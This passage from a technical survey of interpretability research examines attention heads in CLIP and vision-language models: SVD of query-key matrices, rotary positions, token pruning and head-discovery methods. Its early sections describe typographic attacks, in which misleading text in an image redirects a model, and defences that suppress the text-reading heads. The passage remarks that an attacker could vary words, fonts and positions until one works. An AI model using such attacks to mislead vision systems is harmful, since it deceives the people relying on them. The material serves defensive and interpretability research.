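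Even a specific effect is weaker evidence than a step-by-step account of the mechanism. The steering directions come from comparing images with and without text, so subtracting them could work at any point the text signal passes through. A successful subtraction therefore doesn't show which head recognises letters, or where the model links those letters to the concept of an espresso. The paper also describes the intervention both as a change to a component's output and as limited to the circuit's edges. If every later component receives the changed output, the experiment tests nodes and provides little evidence about individual connections.

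A defence can also work without knowledge of the model's internals. *QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) replaces suspicious text in an image with two unrelated phrases in turn and checks whether a vision-language model gives the same answer both times. This corrected 68% to 75% of the errors caused by attacks and made at most about 1% of correct answers incorrect.

### The heads that read text

*Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) gives a more detailed account of the attack, although its circuits consist of attention heads rather than edges. Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues trained linear probes on the CLS token of OpenCLIP models to predict the word written on an image. The probes did poorly in early layers, improved sharply in the second half of the network and exceeded 99% accuracy at the end. Attention layers raised the probes' accuracy, while MLP layers tended to lower it.

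To find the heads responsible, they added text to the bottom two rows of patches in 10,000 photographs and measured what share of each head's attention from the CLS token to the patches went to those rows. A few heads stood out, all in the second half of the network. They then set the heads' outputs to the CLS token to zero, starting with the highest-scoring heads. They skipped any head whose removal didn't help and stopped before accuracy on clean images fell by a full point. The resulting circuits contained at most 10.1% of the heads.

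Silencing those heads raised accuracy on ImageNet-100 pictures with added text by 17 to 22 points, depending on the model. Accuracy on clean datasets mostly fell by less than one point, though ViT-L lost 1.7 points at recognising aircraft. Misleading text reduced the accuracy of a CLIP model for diagnosing skin lesions by up to 22%, and this defence recovered most of that loss.

The highest-scoring head in ViT-B (layer 6, head 5) attends mostly to the CLS token when an image has no text, and shifts towards the patches when text appears. Some ordinary photographs also caused this shift, and these turned out to contain watermarks or copyright tags. Hufe and colleagues weakened the attacks by forcing the circuit's heads to attend more to the CLS token, and strengthened them by forcing the heads to attend more to the patches. This test identifies part of the mechanism, a route from text patches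 through particular heads to the CLS token.

It also helps explain an apparent conflict with Vi-CD, where steering edges into early layers was enough to suppress attacks. The patches probably carry the text signal early on, and the late heads then move it to the CLS token. Vi-CD steers the patches, whereas Hufe and colleagues' probes read only CLS.

Later methods look at what a head reads from the text as well as where it attends. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, pick random directions in a head's 64-dimensional value space. If $V_j$ is how far patch $j$'s value points along a direction and $F = \sum_j A_j V_j$ is the head's output along it, then raising the attention score $s_j$ changes that output by

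$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial s_j} = A_j\,(V_j - F)$$

A patch scores highly if the head attends to it and it has more of the direction than the head's average. The heads to suppress are those whose high-scoring patches contain text.

The same group's *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* replaces the random directions with sparse features learned separately for each head. It also adds a version that suppresses a head only when the head's output to CLS is unusually large compared with its output on text-free images. The table gives average accuracy over five OpenCLIP models, on clean images and on three sets of pictures with misleading text:

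| Defence | Clean ImageNet-100 | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 55.1% |
| Defense-Prefix (a trained addition to the text prompt) | 81.4% | 63.6% | 67.8% | 67.8% |
| Dyslexify | 81.3% | 66.1% | 63.7% | 70.9% |
| Text heads always suppressed | 81.1% | 70.8% | 75.8% | 71.6% |
| Text heads suppressed when unusually active | 81.2% | 69.4% | 73.0% | 70.5% |

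On average, the conditional version protects slightly less and does almost no better on clean images. It makes a larger difference when the features are used to select heads by another measure, how similar the images that activate them are to each other. In the largest model, ViT-bigG/14, it then reduces the clean-image loss from 2.9 points to 0.4.

None of these figures come from tests against attackers who know about the defence. Hufe and colleagues say such tests aren't feasible because typographic attacks aren't differentiable, but an attacker could try different words, fonts and positions until one works.

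Protecting the CLS token is not enough for models such as LLaVA, because information about text in the image can still reach the language model through the patch vectors. For these models, Liu and colleagues set the text heads' outputs to zero at every token, and report substantially better answers to questions about images with misleading text.

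## Attention between text and image in generative vision-language models

LLaVA-1.5-7B uses a CLIP encoder to turn an image into 576 patch vectors. A small learned network maps each vector to the language model's width of 4,096, and the language model uses the results to answer questions about the image. *Listening makes Vision Clear for VLMs* (2026) describes the input sequence as the image tokens, followed by the prompt and then the answer generated so far. The language model has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, according to *Visual Attention Drifts, but Anchors Hold* (2026).

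Because of the language model's causal mask, the image tokens can't attend to the question that follows them, so their vectors are the same in every layer whatever the user asks. The question can affect which parts of the picture the model uses only through attention from text tokens to image tokens.

### The weight matrix and the score matrix

Two different matrices describe this attention. The query-key matrix $W_Q W_K^\top$ is the same for every input. In LLaVA-1.5-7B it has 4,096 rows and columns and a rank of at most 128, the width of a head. The scores for one question and one image form a second matrix. With the text vectors as the rows of $X_{\text{txt}}$ and the image vectors as the rows of $X_{\text{img}}$, and leaving position aside,

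$$T = X_{\text{txt}}\, W_Q W_K^\top X_{\text{img}}^\top$$

$T$ has one row per text token and one column per image token. Its rank can't exceed the smallest of the number of text tokens, the number of image tokens and the head width. A 20-token question limits the rank to at most 20, so a low rank may reflect a short question rather than a property of the head.

The modes of the two matrices can also differ. The toy head's query-key matrix, $6\,e_1 e_2^\top + 1\,e_2 e_1^\top$, has a strong mode and a weak one. Suppose the text tokens are (0, 3) and (0, 1), and the patches are (2, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Then

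$$T = \begin{pmatrix} 6 & 3 & 0 \\ 2 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix has a single mode, which comes entirely from the head's weak mode. The strong mode contributes nothing because neither text token has a component along axis 1.

### Rotary positions

LLaVA's language model, like most current ones, uses rotary position embeddings. As in DINOv3, each head therefore has a separate query-key matrix $W_Q R_\Delta W_K^\top$ for every offset, but here the offset is a single number, $\Delta = p_i - p_j$, the query token's position in the sequence minus the key token's. The matrix $R_\Delta = R_{p_i} R_{p_j}^\top$ combines the rotations applied to the query and the key. When a 20-token question directly follows 576 image tokens, the offsets between question and image tokens run from 1 to 595. The plain product $W_Q W_K^\top$ is the matrix for offset 0, which never occurs between a text token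 and an image token.

The toy head shows how much can change. At an offset that rotates its two coordinates by a quarter turn, the matrix becomes (without the unused third axis)

$$W_Q \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} W_K^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & -3 \end{pmatrix}$$

A query on axis 1 used to match keys on axis 2 and now matches keys on axis 1. The singular values have changed from 6 and 1 to 3 and 2.

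A wider head rotates its coordinates in pairs, each at its own speed. *LeRoPE* (2026) calls these pairs bands. A head of width 128 has 64 of them, and its query-key matrix splits into one term per band:

$$W_Q R_\Delta W_K^\top = \sum_{m=0}^{63} W_Q^{(m)} \begin{pmatrix} \cos \Delta\theta_m & \sin \Delta\theta_m \\ -\sin \Delta\theta_m & \cos \Delta\theta_m \end{pmatrix} W_K^{(m)\top}$$

Here $W_Q^{(m)}$ and $W_K^{(m)}$ are the two columns of each factor that belong to band $m$, so every term has a rank of at most two. Band $m$ turns by $\theta_m = B^{-2m/128}$ radians per token (*FASA*, 2026), and LLaVA-1.5 uses $B = 10{,}000$. Over the 576 image tokens, the fastest band, at one radian per token, completes more than 90 turns, while the slowest turns by less than 4 degrees. About 15 of the 64 bands turn by less than 30 degrees over the image tokens, so a fixed matrix describes them fairly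 well.

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, recover a single matrix per head by moving the rotation into the token vectors. If $W_Q^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $W_Q$, so that $W_Q^{+} W_Q = I$, then

$$\hat{x}_i W_Q R_{p_i} = \big(\hat{x}_i W_Q R_{p_i} W_Q^{+}\big)\, W_Q$$

Applying the same step to the keys leaves $W_Q W_K^\top$ between two transformed vectors, so one SVD per head is enough. The scores are exact as long as both factors have full rank. But the singular vectors now apply to the transformed tokens, so a mode's direction in the residual stream still changes with position. The choice of $W_Q W_K^\top$ is also a convention, because the same algebra works with the matrix for any other offset, and that matrix has different modes.

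The problem also affects image encoders that rotate queries and keys according to a patch's row and column, including DINOv3 and the encoders of Qwen2-VL, Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral. The CLIP encoder in LLaVA-1.5 uses learned position embeddings instead, so an ordinary SVD works on its query-key matrices but not on those of the language model that follows.

### Keys that several heads share

Many newer models also use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values to save memory. Qwen2.5-VL-7B has 28 query heads and 4 key heads per layer, so seven query heads share each $W_K$. According to *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026), the same rotations apply to all heads.

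Each query head still has its own query-key matrix and its own modes, but the seven matrices in a group share a 128-dimensional key space. Overlap between their key directions therefore follows from the architecture and isn't evidence that the heads learned to work together. Editing $W_K$ to change one head also changes the other six.

Tiwari, Chordia and Prathosh (2026), in *Spectral Query-Key Product Weight Steering for Training-Free VLM Hallucination Mitigation*, avoid this by editing only the queries. They wanted to stop models from describing objects that aren't in the image, and suspected that the strongest query-key modes favour what is generally plausible over what the image shows. They set the largest singular values to zero in every head of the middle third of the layers. For one mode, apart from a small stabilising term, their update amounts to

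$$W_Q^{\text{new}} = (I - u_k u_k^\top)\, W_Q$$

The queries no longer depend on the direction $u_k$, and $W_K$ is unchanged. Tiwari and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't model rotary embeddings. The method picks the directions that are strongest at offset 0 but removes them at every offset.

The table shows the share of captions that mention an absent object, after removing three modes per head in Qwen and Pixtral and one in InternVL:

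| Model | Unedited | Strongest modes removed | Random modes removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 31.4% | 28.6% | 31.3% |
| InternVL3-8B | 33.8% | 33.2% | 34.0% |
| Pixtral-12B | 34.1% | 33.8% | 34.0% |

Only the result for Qwen is sizeable. The researchers also chose the number of modes for each model by its score on this same measure, which favours the edit. The control uses the same number of random modes but doesn't match the strongest modes in size, so it doesn't rule out that any equally large change to the weights would have a similar effect. There may also be a labelling error, since the paper reports that about 65% of the objects in Qwen's captions are absent from the images, which is hard to reconcile with errors in only 31% of captions.

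The effect of removing modes depended strongly on layer depth. Removing the top three modes in Qwen's early layers, where they account for up to 36% of a head's squared singular values, produced captions that named no objects. Editing the middle layers hardly changed average attention to the image in those layers but raised it by about 0.4 percentage points in each later layer.

### QViD: choosing which image tokens to keep

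Athi, Ankireddy and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Token Pruning via Query-Vision Interaction Decomposition*, decompose the score matrix $T$ instead of the weights. Their method, QViD, uses it to drop image tokens that a question doesn't need, which makes the model cheaper to run. It requires no training and has four steps:

1. In layer 3, multiply the question tokens' queries by the image tokens' keys to get $T$ for each head, leaving out the rotations.
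2. Compute the SVD of $T$ and take the first 16 right singular vectors, or as many as there are if the question has fewer than 16 tokens.
3. Give image token $j$ the score $s_j = \sum_k V_{jk}^2$, where $V_{jk}$ is its entry in the $k$-th of these vectors.
4. Average the scores over the heads and pass only the highest-scoring image tokens to the remaining layers.

Athi and colleagues leave out the rotations because the rotations can favour patches that happen to be close to the question in the sequence. The table gives average benchmark performance as a share of what the same model achieves with all its tokens. V²Drop, the main method they compare against, drops the tokens whose vectors change least between layers.

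| Model | Image tokens kept | QViD | V²Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 192 of 576 | 98.1% | 97.6% |
| | 128 of 576 | 96.4% | 94.0% |
| | 64 of 576 | 90.4% | 86.9% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 33.3% | 93.4% | 90.4% |
| | 22.2% | 90.1% | 84.8% |
| | 11.1% | 81.7% | 62.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B (video) | 25% | 97.7% | 97.5% |
| | 15% | 94.2% | 91.7% |
| | 10% | 91.2% | 69.4% |

QViD's lead grows as fewer tokens remain. On Qwen2-VL with a third of the tokens remaining, much of the lead comes from TextVQA, a benchmark of questions about writing in images, where QViD scores 79.0 and V²Drop 53.4. V²Drop does better on three of the other seven measures. With 64 tokens, QViD cuts LLaVA's computation by 71.5%, but the time per image falls only from 100 to 80 milliseconds.

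### What pruning says about mechanism

Athi and colleagues found that the singular values of $T$ fall quickly on six benchmarks, though they give no figure for the share held by the first few. They conclude that a few dominant modes hold most of the information relevant to the question, but their ablations complicate this. With 64 tokens kept, LLaVA's relative performance on five benchmarks was 62.2% when QViD used only the first mode, 78.7% with two, 89.9% with four and about 91% with eight or sixteen. Weighting every mode by its squared singular value gave only 70.3%. The strongest mode is therefore a poor guide on its own, and QViD does well because it gives weaker modes the same weight as stronger ones.

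A small example suggests why. Suppose two words have these scores with three patches:

$$T = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 1 & 0 \\ 10 & -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first patch matches both words equally and forms the strong mode. The second patch forms the weak mode and is the only one that distinguishes between the words. Squared scores give the first patch 100 times the weight of the second, whereas QViD gives both a score of 1. A patch that matches every word may have little to do with the question.

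The ablation is partly confounded because the weighted version appears to pool all heads into one matrix, which lets heads with large scores dominate. When a question has 16 tokens or fewer, QViD keeps every mode of $T$ rather than selecting the dominant ones.

Good performance after pruning shows that the model didn't need the dropped patches, given the ones that remained, and that the queries and keys in layer 3 contain enough information to identify them. It doesn't show that the model selects patches this way, because the model also uses the rotations, the softmax and the sizes of the scores, which QViD discards. The remaining patches may also contain information from the dropped ones, because the image encoder and the first layers have already mixed information across patches. Scoring the patches with an unrelated question would show how much of QViD's success depends on the question.

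### Where image information reaches the text

Experiments that block individual routes suggest that the question tokens in an early layer are not the main route for image information. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models*, asked ten models to name the main object in a photograph. They stopped heads from reading the image by replacing the image's keys and values with averages. When they blocked one head at a time in LLaVA-1.5-7B, in 80% of cases no head accounted for more than 5% of the answer's logit.

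They then blocked many different sets of heads and fitted a linear model that predicts the logit from which heads are intact:

$$\hat{\pi} = b + \sum_h \theta_h\, x_h$$

Here $x_h$ is 1 if head $h$ can read the image and 0 if it can't, so $\theta_h$ estimates the head's contribution. The linear model explained more than 77% of the variance on average in every vision-language model. The important heads were mostly in the middle and later layers, and $\theta_h$ had no significant correlation with how strongly a head attended to the image.

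Blocking the question tokens from attending to the image made little difference. When only the tokens that mark the start of the assistant's turn and the last token before the answer could attend to it, LLaVA-1.5-7B kept 97.7% of the logit that its most important heads produced. Kim, Kang and colleagues suggest that the meaning of the question reaches these tokens first, and that matching image information is then added to them. QViD can still predict which patches matter, but at least in this task, its scores don't trace the main route by which image information reaches the answer.

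### Heads that point and heads that write

A head that attends to the right image doesn't necessarily pass on information from it. Park, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Heads That Write, Not Just Point*, tested this with questions about one of several images, in four models from the InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL families. They ranked heads by how often the relevant image got the most attention, computed from queries and keys before rotation. They also ranked heads by how well a small retriever, trained separately for each head, could identify the relevant image from the head's output. The two rankings shared only 35 to 47 of their top 100 heads.

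On a separate benchmark with ten images per question, a single head in each model picked the right image 79% to 84% of the time, compared with 57% for CLIP and 75% for a model trained for retrieval. But disabling heads affected answers most consistently when the heads ranked highly on both lists. Analyzing query-key matrices alone would miss half of this distinction.

The heads identified also depend on the scoring method. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, ranked the heads of Qwen3-VL-8B using 12 versions of a score that measures attention to a target region. When the score used attention from different tokens, such as the question tokens instead of the last token, a median of only 49 of the top 100 heads stayed the same. Rankings from two random halves of the same data shared 96 to 99 of their top 100 heads.

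The researchers then compared the selected heads with random sets of heads from the same layers. Blocking the selected heads from attending to the image harmed answers far more than blocking any of 250 random sets, but only when the researchers had selected the heads by the attention of question tokens in requests such as "Find the truck." Redirecting the selected heads to another part of the image changed answers no more than redirecting random heads did. The effect of redirection varied so widely between random sets that comparing with only one, as some earlier work did, means little.

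This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that question tokens receive little image information. Kadir and Sonntag used the question tokens to select heads, but blocked those heads at every token, including the last tokens before the answer.

### Naming what the heads write

*Head Pursuit*, which found the colour heads in LLaVA-NeXT, offers the strongest evidence so far that researchers can identify heads in these models from their outputs. To find heads for a concept, Basile and colleagues restrict the language model's vocabulary to words for that concept and rank heads by how much of the variance in each head's output those words explain.

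For image classification, they used the class names as the words and reversed the sign of the outputs of the top 32 heads, about 3% of all heads. This severely reduced accuracy on all six datasets, while reversing random heads in the same layers lowered it much less. The selected heads overlapped between related tasks, such as the two datasets of digits and the two of satellite and aerial images. Reversing the heads selected for digits also hurt recognition of traffic signs, many of which contain numbers.

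Conversely, multiplying the outputs of 32 selected heads by five increased the number of colour, sentiment or quantity words in captions by more than 60%. In one example, amplifying 16 colour heads changed a caption that mentioned a dachshund in a pink sweater so that it also described the dog as black and brown.

These interventions show that a head affects which words the model produces. Because they change the head at every token, they don't show whether it brings information from the image to the text or processes words already in the caption. Basile and colleagues propose rescaling heads only at image tokens as a next step, which would help distinguish the two.

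## Whether singular directions are the model's units of computation

Much of the work on singular modes treats each mode as a unit, one kind of thing that a head matches or moves. The argument for doing so has three steps:

1. A head affects the rest of the model only through its query-key matrix and its value-output matrix.
2. SVD splits each matrix into modes. If the singular values all differ, it can do so in only one way, apart from signs, and the largest modes give the best approximation of any chosen rank.
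3. The singular modes are therefore the pieces that the model computes with.

Leaving biases and rotary embeddings aside, the first two steps are correct, but the third doesn't follow from them. The decomposition is unique because it requires the directions to be at right angles to each other, and nothing in training imposes that on the model's features (directions that represent properties such as "red" or "wheel"). The approximation is best only if all input directions matter equally.

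### Features that are not at right angles

A small example shows what can go wrong. Suppose a head matches dogs with dogs and cats with cats. The features $f_1$ for dogs and $f_2$ for cats have length one and lie 60 degrees apart, because the two animals look somewhat alike:

$$f_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.87 \\ 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad f_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.87 \\ -0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W = f_1 f_1^\top + f_2 f_2^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

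The singular values are 1.5 and 0.5, and the singular vectors are the two axes. The first bisects the angle between the features and the second is perpendicular to the first, so neither is a feature. A researcher might label the first mode "pet" and the second "dog rather than cat".

A dog patch scores 1.25 with another dog patch and 1 with a cat patch. The first mode adds 1.125 to both scores, so its contribution cancels in the softmax. The second mode adds 0.125 to the dog score and subtracts 0.125 from the cat score, which accounts for the head's entire preference for the dog patch. But the first mode accounts for 90% of the sum of the squared singular values, so the best rank-one approximation keeps only that mode and gives both patches the same score.

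We can't identify the two features from the weights alone, because other pairs of directions give the same matrix. For example, $W$ also equals $g_1 g_1^\top + g_2 g_2^\top$ with $g_1 = (1.06, 0.35)^\top$ and $g_2 = (-0.61, 0.61)^\top$. SVD returns the pair whose directions are orthogonal. To find out which pair the model uses, we need information about what appears in its inputs.

A head may also respond to more features than it has modes. If three unit-length features lie 120 degrees apart in a plane, the sum of their outer products, $f_1 f_1^\top + f_2 f_2^\top + f_3 f_3^\top$, is 1.5 times the identity matrix. Both singular values are 1.5, and any two perpendicular directions in the plane are equally valid singular vectors.

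### Near ties and functions shared between heads

Exact ties between singular values are rare in trained models, but near ties cause almost the same problem. Adding 0.01 to both off-diagonal entries of a diagonal matrix with diagonal entries 1.01 and 1 turns its singular vectors by 32 degrees. The same change turns those of the dog and cat matrix by 0.6 degrees.

If the 64 singular values of a head fell from 10 to 1 by a constant ratio, each would be less than 4% larger than the next. A little more training could then mix neighbouring modes and change their labels while barely changing the head's behaviour. When two modes have nearly equal singular values, the plane they span is far more stable than either direction in it, so a researcher can treat them as a group. Adding a little noise to the weights and repeating the SVD shows which modes need to be grouped.

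Decomposing one head at a time also misses what several heads do together. Suppose two heads attend to the same patches and read the same direction, but one writes (1, 1) and the other writes (1, −1). Together they write (2, 0), a direction that appears in neither head's SVD. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that the parts they extracted from a small language model's attention layers typically spanned several heads. The same may be true of vision transformers, where Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi found that many components encode the same feature.

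### Which modes real images use

A large singular value has no effect if the token vectors have no component along that mode. *SVD-Attention*, from October 2026, therefore scores each mode of a query-key matrix by its singular value and by how much real tokens vary along it:

$$I_k = \sigma_k \sqrt{\text{var}(\hat{x} u_k)\;\text{var}(\hat{x} v_k)}$$

The method computes both variances across the tokens of each input and averages them over a sample of inputs (20,000 images for ImageNet). It uses variance because a mode cancels in the softmax when all keys have the same coordinate on it.

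The formula treats queries and keys alike, but softmax does not. If every query has a coordinate of 3 on a mode with singular value 2, and the keys have coordinates of 0 or 1, the mode adds either 0 or 6 to a patch's score. This is a strong preference for certain patches, yet the formula gives the mode an importance of zero because the queries don't vary.

To test the scores, the researchers kept the smallest set of modes that accounted for 90% of each head's total importance and discarded the rest, without retraining. The table shows the results for ViT-B/16. The share of modes removed is an estimate based on the computational savings the paper reports.

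| Layers cut (from 0) | Modes removed in those layers | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 81.1% |
| 0–2 | about 55% | 77.2% |
| 3–5 | about 24% | 77.9% |
| 6–8 | about 17% | 77.9% |
| 9–11 | about 14% | 71.6% |
| All 12 | about 28% | 47.9% |

More than half of the modes in the first three layers held only a tenth of the importance, so images leave much of those heads' capacity unused. In the last three layers, removing about one mode in seven lowered accuracy by more than nine points. The paper singles out layers 6 to 8 as the most redundant, but removing modes there left accuracy only 0.02 points higher than removing them from layers 3 to 5. Layers 0 to 2 lost about three times as many modes as layers 6 to 8, but accuracy fell by less than one additional point.

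The cuts reduced performance less in other vision models. Swin-B lost 0.03 points when the method cut layers 4 to 7 and 8.4 points when it cut all 24 layers. DPT-Large, which labels every pixel of a scene, lost no mean intersection over union when the method cut the least affected group of layers and 2.7 points when it cut every layer.

Ranking modes by singular value alone gave slightly worse results than ranking them by the data-based score. In layers 6 to 8 of ViT-B, the data-based ranking led by 0.1 points when a tenth of the importance was discarded and by 0.7 points when three tenths was discarded. The difference was far larger in RoBERTa, a language model. In four of its middle layers, ranking by singular value kept about ten more modes per head but scored only 20.7 on a question-answering test, while the data-based ranking scored 59.8.

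Oddly, discarding the least important tenth of the modes in ViT-B lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, while discarding the next two tenths lowered it by only another 1.1. Biases might explain this. The method's new query and key matrices use different coordinates from the originals, and its formulas leave out biases. If the experiments kept the model's original bias vectors, these would no longer match the new coordinates, and accuracy would fall no matter how few modes the method removed.

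Small singular values can also reflect something the model has learned. *Small Singular Values Matter* compares the weight matrices of trained transformers with random matrices and finds clear differences among the smallest singular values as well as the largest. The singular vectors for these values overlap considerably with the main directions of variation in the models' activations.

These truncation experiments measure how many directions a head needs, but they cannot show that individual modes are units of computation. Once a method has chosen which modes to keep, any other set of directions spanning the same subspaces can describe the same matrix equally accurately.

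### The evidence in favour

The idea that singular vectors can be read like labels goes back at least to a 2022 online forum post about the language model GPT-2 Medium. The post describes multiplying the singular vectors of value-output and MLP matrices by the matrix that gives each word its score, and listing the highest-scoring words. Many lists had a clear theme, but lists from random matrices did not. In one late head, one mode had words for fire at one end and words for ice at the other. Removing this mode lowered the probability of "fire" more than removing the head's other modes did, although removing one mode rarely changed the model's overall behaviour. The method worked much less well on query-key matrices.

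*SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* (2026) makes a similar case for the MLPs of GPT-2 models. Its method pairs a direction that detects a pattern in the input with one that produces an effect in the output, and finds important pathways orders of magnitude faster than methods that train a replacement model.

A readable list of words is weak evidence that a direction is a unit of computation, because a blend of related features also produces a readable list. For example, the first mode of the dog and cat matrix, which blends the two, would produce a list of words about pets.

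Ahmad and colleagues tested modes by their effect on behaviour. They decomposed all the query-key, value-output, MLP input and MLP output matrices of GPT-2 Small, with the biases built in. For each mode they then learned a number $m_k$ between 0 and 1. In all but the query-key matrices, $m_k$ mixes the mode's normal input $x$ with its input $x'$ from an altered sentence:

$$\text{output} = \sum_k \big(m_k\, x + (1 - m_k)\, x'\big)\, u_k\, \sigma_k\, v_k^\top$$

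In the query-key matrices, $m_k$ scales the mode down. The training loss penalises both deviation from the original model's predictions and the sum of the $m_k$, so $m_k$ stays high only if the task requires that mode.

They used three tasks. In the first, the model should complete the sentence about John and Mary in a shop with the right name. In the second, it should give the end year of an event, which must be later than the start year. In the third, it should predict "he" or "she" after a person's name. KL divergence measures how far the reduced model's predicted probabilities are from the original's, with 0 meaning no difference.

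| Task | Modes kept | KL divergence | Accuracy, reduced and full model | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 8.7% | 0.21 | 70%, 79% | 77% |
| Years | 4.8% | 0.23 | not given | 33% |
| Pronouns | 3.2% | 0.13 | 75%, 77% | 86% |

A few percent of the modes reproduce much of the behaviour on two of the tasks, but the match is poor on the task involving years. The learned selection has a much lower KL divergence than selecting the largest modes or random ones. One mode in the last layer has a singular value of 22, more than twice that of any other pronoun mode the paper lists, and writes towards "her" and "herself". It is almost equally active for men and women, so it can't help choose the pronoun, and its $m_k$ is close to zero.

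Ahmad and colleagues also found several functions in a single head that earlier work had described as copying names. One of its query-key modes separates names from actions such as "went", another marks names (especially at their first mention), and the strongest marks the first token of the text.

In a causal test, replacing the activations of the pronoun modes with their averages for the opposite gender changed 83.5% of the model's "he" predictions to "she", but only 4.7% of its "she" predictions to "he". Doubling the strength of the modes raised these figures to 100% and 67%, and making them five times as strong reversed every prediction. The unamplified results are the most informative, because amplification pushes the activations beyond their normal range.

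These experiments show that some singular modes affect particular predictions, but not that singular modes are better units than other directions, because the method only chooses among singular modes. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that treating singular directions as meaningful subroutines has no formal justification.

### When singular vectors should match features

Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, provide part of the justification for treating singular directions as units of computation. They trained a toy model to store 20 features in 10 dimensions while an attention head learned to respond when one feature was in the query and another was in the key. Without the head, the features settled into ten opposite pairs. With it, the two features relevant to the head became orthogonal to all the others, and the head's leading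 singular vectors aligned with them. In a larger version, with 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 relevant pairs, all 40 relevant features aligned with singular vectors.

They also proved what a trained head's matrix looks like if it should respond to a single pair, $x_1$ in the query and $y_1$ in the key. It has one mode, with

$$u_1 \propto \Sigma_X^{-1} x_1, \qquad v_1 \propto \Sigma_Y^{-1} y_1$$

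where $\Sigma_X$ is the sum of $x x^\top$ over all the features that can occur in queries, and $\Sigma_Y$ is the same sum for keys. If the features spread equally in all directions, both matrices are multiples of the identity and the singular vectors match the features exactly.

Otherwise they can differ. Suppose the dog and cat features are the only ones that occur in queries, and the head should respond only to dogs. Then $\Sigma_X$ has 1.5 and 0.5 on its diagonal, and $u_1$ points along (0.5, 0.87). This is the best direction for detecting dogs without reacting to cats, because it is at right angles to the cat feature, but it is 30 degrees away from the dog feature. So even a mode with a single clear function can have a singular vector that differs from the feature the mode detects.

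In the toy model, the features only had to suit one head. ViT-B/16 has 144 heads that share 768 dimensions. If each head used just six features of its own, there would be 864 features, too many for all to be at right angles to one another.

Features can't be observed directly in real models, so Franco and colleagues tested whether a few modes supply most of an attention score, as they should under alignment. They found this in the language models GPT-2 and Pythia. But a sparse score doesn't imply alignment. In the dog and cat example, the first mode supplies 90% of the score between two dogs, although neither mode is a feature.

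### Comparing queries and keys that differ in one property

The alternatives to SVD of the weights use data to choose the directions. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* starts from a property that the researcher has chosen. For each query, the method takes a key that matches it on this property and another that doesn't, with everything else held the same. It then averages the products of queries and keys over many such pairs and subtracts:

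$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\big[q^\top k \mid \text{match}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[q^\top k \mid \text{no match}\big]$$

An SVD of $\Delta C$ gives the directions in the head's query and key spaces that carry the property. The property's dimension is the number of modes needed to account for 99% of the squared norm of $\Delta C$.

In toy heads built around two known properties, the method recovered the right dimensions as long as the properties' combined dimension did not exceed the head width. Beyond that, the properties overlapped and the estimates were wrong.

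The researchers then applied the method to Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B. In Llama heads that pick out list items of a requested kind, categories such as fruits and animals each took up one dimension. Swapping the parts of two keys that lay in the space of five categories moved much, but not all, of the attention from one item to the other. In heads that recall which object is in which box, an object's place in the list took up two or three dimensions and its identity nine or ten, so no single singular mode can represent either property.

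The method assumes the researcher knows which properties to look for and can vary them one at a time. It is easy to change one word in a prompt, but changing one property of a photographed object usually alters many patches in other ways. Drawn or computer-generated images would therefore be a better place to start.

### Expanding attention scores over learned features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, don't need to choose properties in advance. They use sparse autoencoders to write each token vector in Claude 3.5 Haiku as a sum of learned features. With $d_s$ for the direction of feature $s$ (as a row) and $a_{i,s}$ for its strength in token $i$, the attention score becomes a sum over pairs of features:

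$$x_i W_Q W_K^\top x_j^\top = \sum_{s,t} a_{i,s}\, a_{j,t}\; d_s W_Q W_K^\top d_t^\top + \text{bias and error terms}$$

Unlike singular modes, the features don't have to be at right angles.

In one text, the model had to complete a second mention of "Aunt" with "Sally". The heads that retrieved the name matched features for names in general and, separately, for names of aunts and uncles. Scaling down the aunt-and-uncle feature in the keys of 3% to 10% of the model's heads made it predict generic names for aunts instead.

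Another experiment tested the model on whether a banana is yellow or red. Some heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the colour was right for a banana, and others did so when it was wrong. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the queries of these heads changed the model's answer from "yes" to "no". The eigenvalues of the query-key matrices tended to be positive in the first group of heads and negative in the second, so the difference was partly visible from the weights alone.

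The approach depends on the quality of the learned features. In one case, error terms hid how the model recognised the right answer to a multiple-choice question. The expansion also explains attention scores rather than attention weights, and Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find out why a head ignored the other tokens.

The number of features is a further obstacle in vision. *Prisma*'s sparse autoencoders for CLIP often needed 500 active features per patch. A single score between two such patches has 250,000 terms, one for each pair of features, compared with 64 for the singular modes.

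### Learning the parts of a weight matrix

Parameter decomposition splits the weights themselves, as SVD does, but learns the pieces from the model's behaviour. Bushnaq and colleagues write each weight matrix as a sum of matrices of rank one, with more of them than the rank of the matrix if necessary and no requirement of right angles. A separate network predicts how important each piece is for each token, from 0 to 1. Training then has two main aims:

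- As few pieces as possible should be important for any one token.
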